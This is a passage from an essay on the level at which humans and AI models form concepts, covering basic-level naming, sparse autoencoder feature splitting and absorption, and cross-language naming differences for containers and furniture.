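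Art is the closest case to furniture by a known maker. Belke, Leder and colleagues (2010), in *When a Picasso is a "Picasso"*, found that people recognised artworks by the artist's name faster than they recognised other objects at a comparably specific level. Seeing the artist's name first also sped up responses to artworks, while specific names did not speed up responses to other objects. They conclude that the artist's name is a main entry point for recognising art. For paintings, at least, the maker is part of an ordinary human concept and not just a variable that a modeller added to fix a correlation.

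Communities can also differ in how specifically they name things. Tanaka and Philibert cite a 1978 study in which American city children called plants by broad names such as "tree", while Tzeltal Mayan children in Mexico used names as specific as "oak". They reconcile this with Rosch's work by arguing that similarities among objects favour one level for everybody, but a person's experience and purposes determine which level that person uses first.

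The coarse concept is still useful, even to experts. In a third experiment, Tanaka and Taylor measured how quickly people could confirm that a picture matched a word. Experts were as fast with "robin" as with "bird", and Tanaka and Philibert note that experts and novices were equally fast with the basic names. Experts had gained a finer level without becoming slower at the basic one. It is reasonable to expect an AI with a finer latent to be able to answer at either level too, as a dealer can.

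### The level at which AI models name things

By this standard, vision-language models do fairly well. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D. Both tended to use basic-level names, as people do. They also reproduced two subtler human patterns, a difference between living and non-living things and a shift towards more specific names with expertise. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so a model apparently doesn't need to be especially powerful to learn the level at which people name things.

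A model that calls both a Thonet chair and a mid-century chair "chair" has already merged the two correctly, at least for naming. Sawyer and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the human data the models learned from, which seems right. Captions provide an enormous number of labelled examples, mostly at the basic level. The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI would find "chair" from photographs and measurements alone, and we can infer little from it about systems trained on data that nobody has described in words.

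Names are also only outputs, so a researcher who wants to check or change how a model uses a concept has to find that concept in the model's internal activity.

### Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for this. They are small networks that rewrite a larger network's activity as a combination of features, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. In the notation of *C²R* (2026), the activity x becomes a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, from which the autoencoder tries to rebuild x:

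f = φ(We x + be)

x̂ = Wd f + bd

Training adjusts the weights We and Wd and the offsets be and bd to make x̂ close to x while using few features at a time. The function φ is fixed and sets weak values to zero. A simple loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active feature.

This penalty works against kinds. An autoencoder could describe an Art Deco chair with two features or with one, and rebuild the activity equally well:

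| Description | Active features | Penalty | Features needed for 10 kinds and 6 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chair" and "Art Deco" | 2 | 2λ | 16 |
| "Art Deco chair" | 1 | λ | 60 |

Using the combined feature means fewer features are active each time, and the only drawback is that each combination needs its own feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this problem feature composition and gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces "red" and "triangle". For furniture, the autoencoder has learned features for particular combinations of kind, style, era and maker instead of separate features for each attribute.

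A related problem is splitting, in which a larger dictionary of features replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation marks may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. According to *Tree SAE*, splitting gets worse in a bigger autoencoder. Adding features is the natural way to improve an autoencoder, but it moves the features further from the level of human concepts.

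*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting in a way that also shows how to undo it. If θ is the set of inputs that activate the broad feature, and θ1 to θr are the sets for the narrow ones, then

θ ≈ θ1 ∪ θ2 ∪ … ∪ θr

where the narrow sets hardly overlap. The broad concept is present whenever any of the narrow features is active. This is a merger of states under another name, and the researcher still has to work out which features to combine.

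### Features with blind spots

Absorption is harder to spot. A general feature remains but doesn't respond to some of its cases, because a narrower feature responds to them instead. An autoencoder might have a feature that responds to nearly every chair a researcher tries, and so is labelled "chair", but never responds to tubular steel ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction. It cites a test of many autoencoders in which the mean absorption rate reached about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and feature sparsity.

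If half of a collection's objects are chairs, and a "chair" feature misses 35% of them but never activates on anything else, then someone who sees only that feature still has 0.56 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an object is a chair. Mediation and redundancy guarantee that the AI's whole latent contains the kind, but not that a single feature with the right label does.

Researchers measured absorption by comparing the autoencoder's features with supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a concept directly from the network's activity. A case counts as absorbed when the probe detects the concept but the autoencoder's feature doesn't. The general concept was therefore still in the network and could be recovered with labelled examples, even though the autoencoder had not given it a reliable feature of its own.

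Feature splitting isn't good evidence about the network's own concepts either. The survey cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that the training objective can favour split features even when the data has no finer structure, so an autoencoder with six features for chairs doesn't prove that the network distinguishes six types of chair.

### The penalty sets the grain

A smaller dictionary or a different penalty would give coarser features, but they might not match the concepts people use. An autoencoder with too few features can reduce its errors by merging concepts that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. Dining chairs and dining tables might then share a feature.

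Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared feature is cheaper than several specific ones. They also call this absorption, although here the parent concept takes over from its children instead of losing cases to them. Their example is "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". Let k be the number of specific concepts active at once, and let α be the size of what distinguishes each one from the shared parent. The formula comes from comparing two costs. Using only the parent costs one penalty plus the lost detail, λ + α²k. Using the k specific features costs kλ and loses nothing. The parent is cheaper when λ exceeds

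λc = α²k / (k − 1)

In tests on artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings.

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375 for three active concepts and 0.28 for ten. At a penalty of 0.3, an autoencoder would represent a text about three styles of chair with three specific features, but a text about ten styles with a single feature for chairs. The level of detail depends on the penalty the researcher chose and on how many styles appear together, even though the concept of a chair is the same in both texts.

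The formula has no finite threshold when k = 1. A photograph of one chair normally shows one style, and the specific feature then adds λ to the loss while the parent adds λ + α², so the specific feature gives a lower loss at any penalty. On this account, an autoencoder trained on the activity from catalogue photographs of single objects should be especially prone to lose "chair", although a limited dictionary would favor the parent. Zhang and colleagues don't test this case, but it would be easy to check.

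### Building the coarse level back in

Several recent designs try to keep the general features. The hierarchical autoencoder in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) has a small top level for general concepts. Each general concept has its own smaller autoencoder for refinements, which runs only when the general concept is active. The design follows earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models represent a category with one direction for whether it applies and a separate small space whose points stand for its possible values. If furniture works the same way, "chair" would be a direction and the styles of chair would be points in the space attached to it.

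Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, order their features and require the first few to rebuild the activity reasonably well on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. The early features therefore have to be general. *C²R* keeps the ordinary design but changes the training. It attributes splitting and absorption to the usual objective, which scores each input separately and so doesn't reward using the same feature for all chairs. Adding a penalty for inconsistency between inputs significantly reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse.

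These methods make it more likely that some coarse feature exists, but it may not match the human concept, because a general feature for "metal furniture" could reduce reconstruction errors as well as one for "chair". A hierarchy still shortens the search. In a tree with 1,200 cells at the bottom and a few dozen general features above them, a curator only has to check the general features.

Training on human judgments addresses the choice more directly. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue that people organise concepts from fine to coarse and that vision models fail to capture all of these levels. They trained one model to imitate human similarity judgments, then used it to adjust the representations of other vision models. The adjusted models matched human similarity judgments more closely, including a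 new set covering several levels of detail, and generalised better on other tasks.

Similarity judgments are a kind of label, and they reflect the habits of the people who make them. This raises the question of whose categories the AI should recover.

### Sixty containers in three languages

Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, showed 60 ordinary containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The participants named the containers and also sorted them by similarity. The table gives each container the name that speakers of the language used most often:

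| Language | Number of names | Most common name | Containers with that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | jar | 19 |
| Spanish | 15 | frasco | 28 |
| Chinese | 5 | ping | 40 |

The three groups agreed far more closely about which containers were similar than about which shared a name. Ameel, Storms and colleagues later found the same gap between naming and sorting among Dutch- and French-speaking Belgians, who presumably buy many of the same containers.

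The counts alone show that neither the English names nor the Spanish names are a coarse-graining of the other set. No English name covers more than 19 of the containers, so the 28 that Spanish speakers call "frasco" must be split among at least two English names. The Spanish name therefore doesn't always determine the English one. The English name doesn't always determine the Spanish one either, because there are 15 Spanish names and only 7 English ones. An AI that had learned only one language's categories could not reliably name the containers in the other language.

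Furniture names differ too. English separates seats for one person from seats for several, while Chinese separates hard seats from upholstered ones:

| Object | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Hard seat for one | chair | yizi |
| Upholstered seat for one | chair | shafa |
| Upholstered seat for several | sofa | shafa |

If the three types are equally common, knowing the English name leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the Chinese one. The two names share 0.25 bits of information, but no concept can be read with certainty from each name alone, because "chair" can go with either Chinese name and "shafa" with either English name. The largest exact redund over an English and a Chinese catalogue of these seats is therefore a constant.

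An AI that distinguishes all three types can produce either name perfectly. Forcing it to think in terms of "chair" and "sofa" would make it easier for English speakers to interpret but worse at talking to everyone else. It makes more sense to keep the finer latent and add a separate step for each language that merges the types under that language's names. People may do something similar, since the participants agreed about similarity while using different names.

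### Names that no merger reproduces

A merger can only combine states, so it fails if one state contains objects with different names. Thonet might have made both a chair and a sofa in the same style and decade. An AI whose latent has components for style, era and maker, but none for the number of seats, puts the two in the same state. No grouping of its states can then separate "chair" from "sofa". The photograph and the catalogue entry would both reveal the difference, so they would remain dependent given the latent, and a test of mediation would detect the omission.

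Some naming conventions would escape that test. People sometimes name an object after an older one that it replaced, or after what a company printed on the label. If the catalogue entry gives such a name and nothing in the photograph hints at it, the name creates no dependence between the two traces, so a latent can mediate perfectly between them without containing the name. Redundancy also fails because the photograph doesn't reveal the name, so the guarantee of recovery doesn't apply.

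Use can also change what people call an object, whatever its maker intended. If a café puts a row of old sewing-machine stands under marble tops, customers will call them tables. The stands' style, era and maker are the same, and only their use has changed. To make the AI follow ordinary speech here, a modeller has to add current use to the latent.

When a naming convention belongs to a language, it is probably better not to expand the description of the object to include it. The AI can treat a name as a function of the object's state and the speaker's language, and learn that function from labelled examples in each language. It then needs only one state for a thickly upholstered Thonet armchair, even if one visitor calls it a "chair" and another calls it a "shafa".
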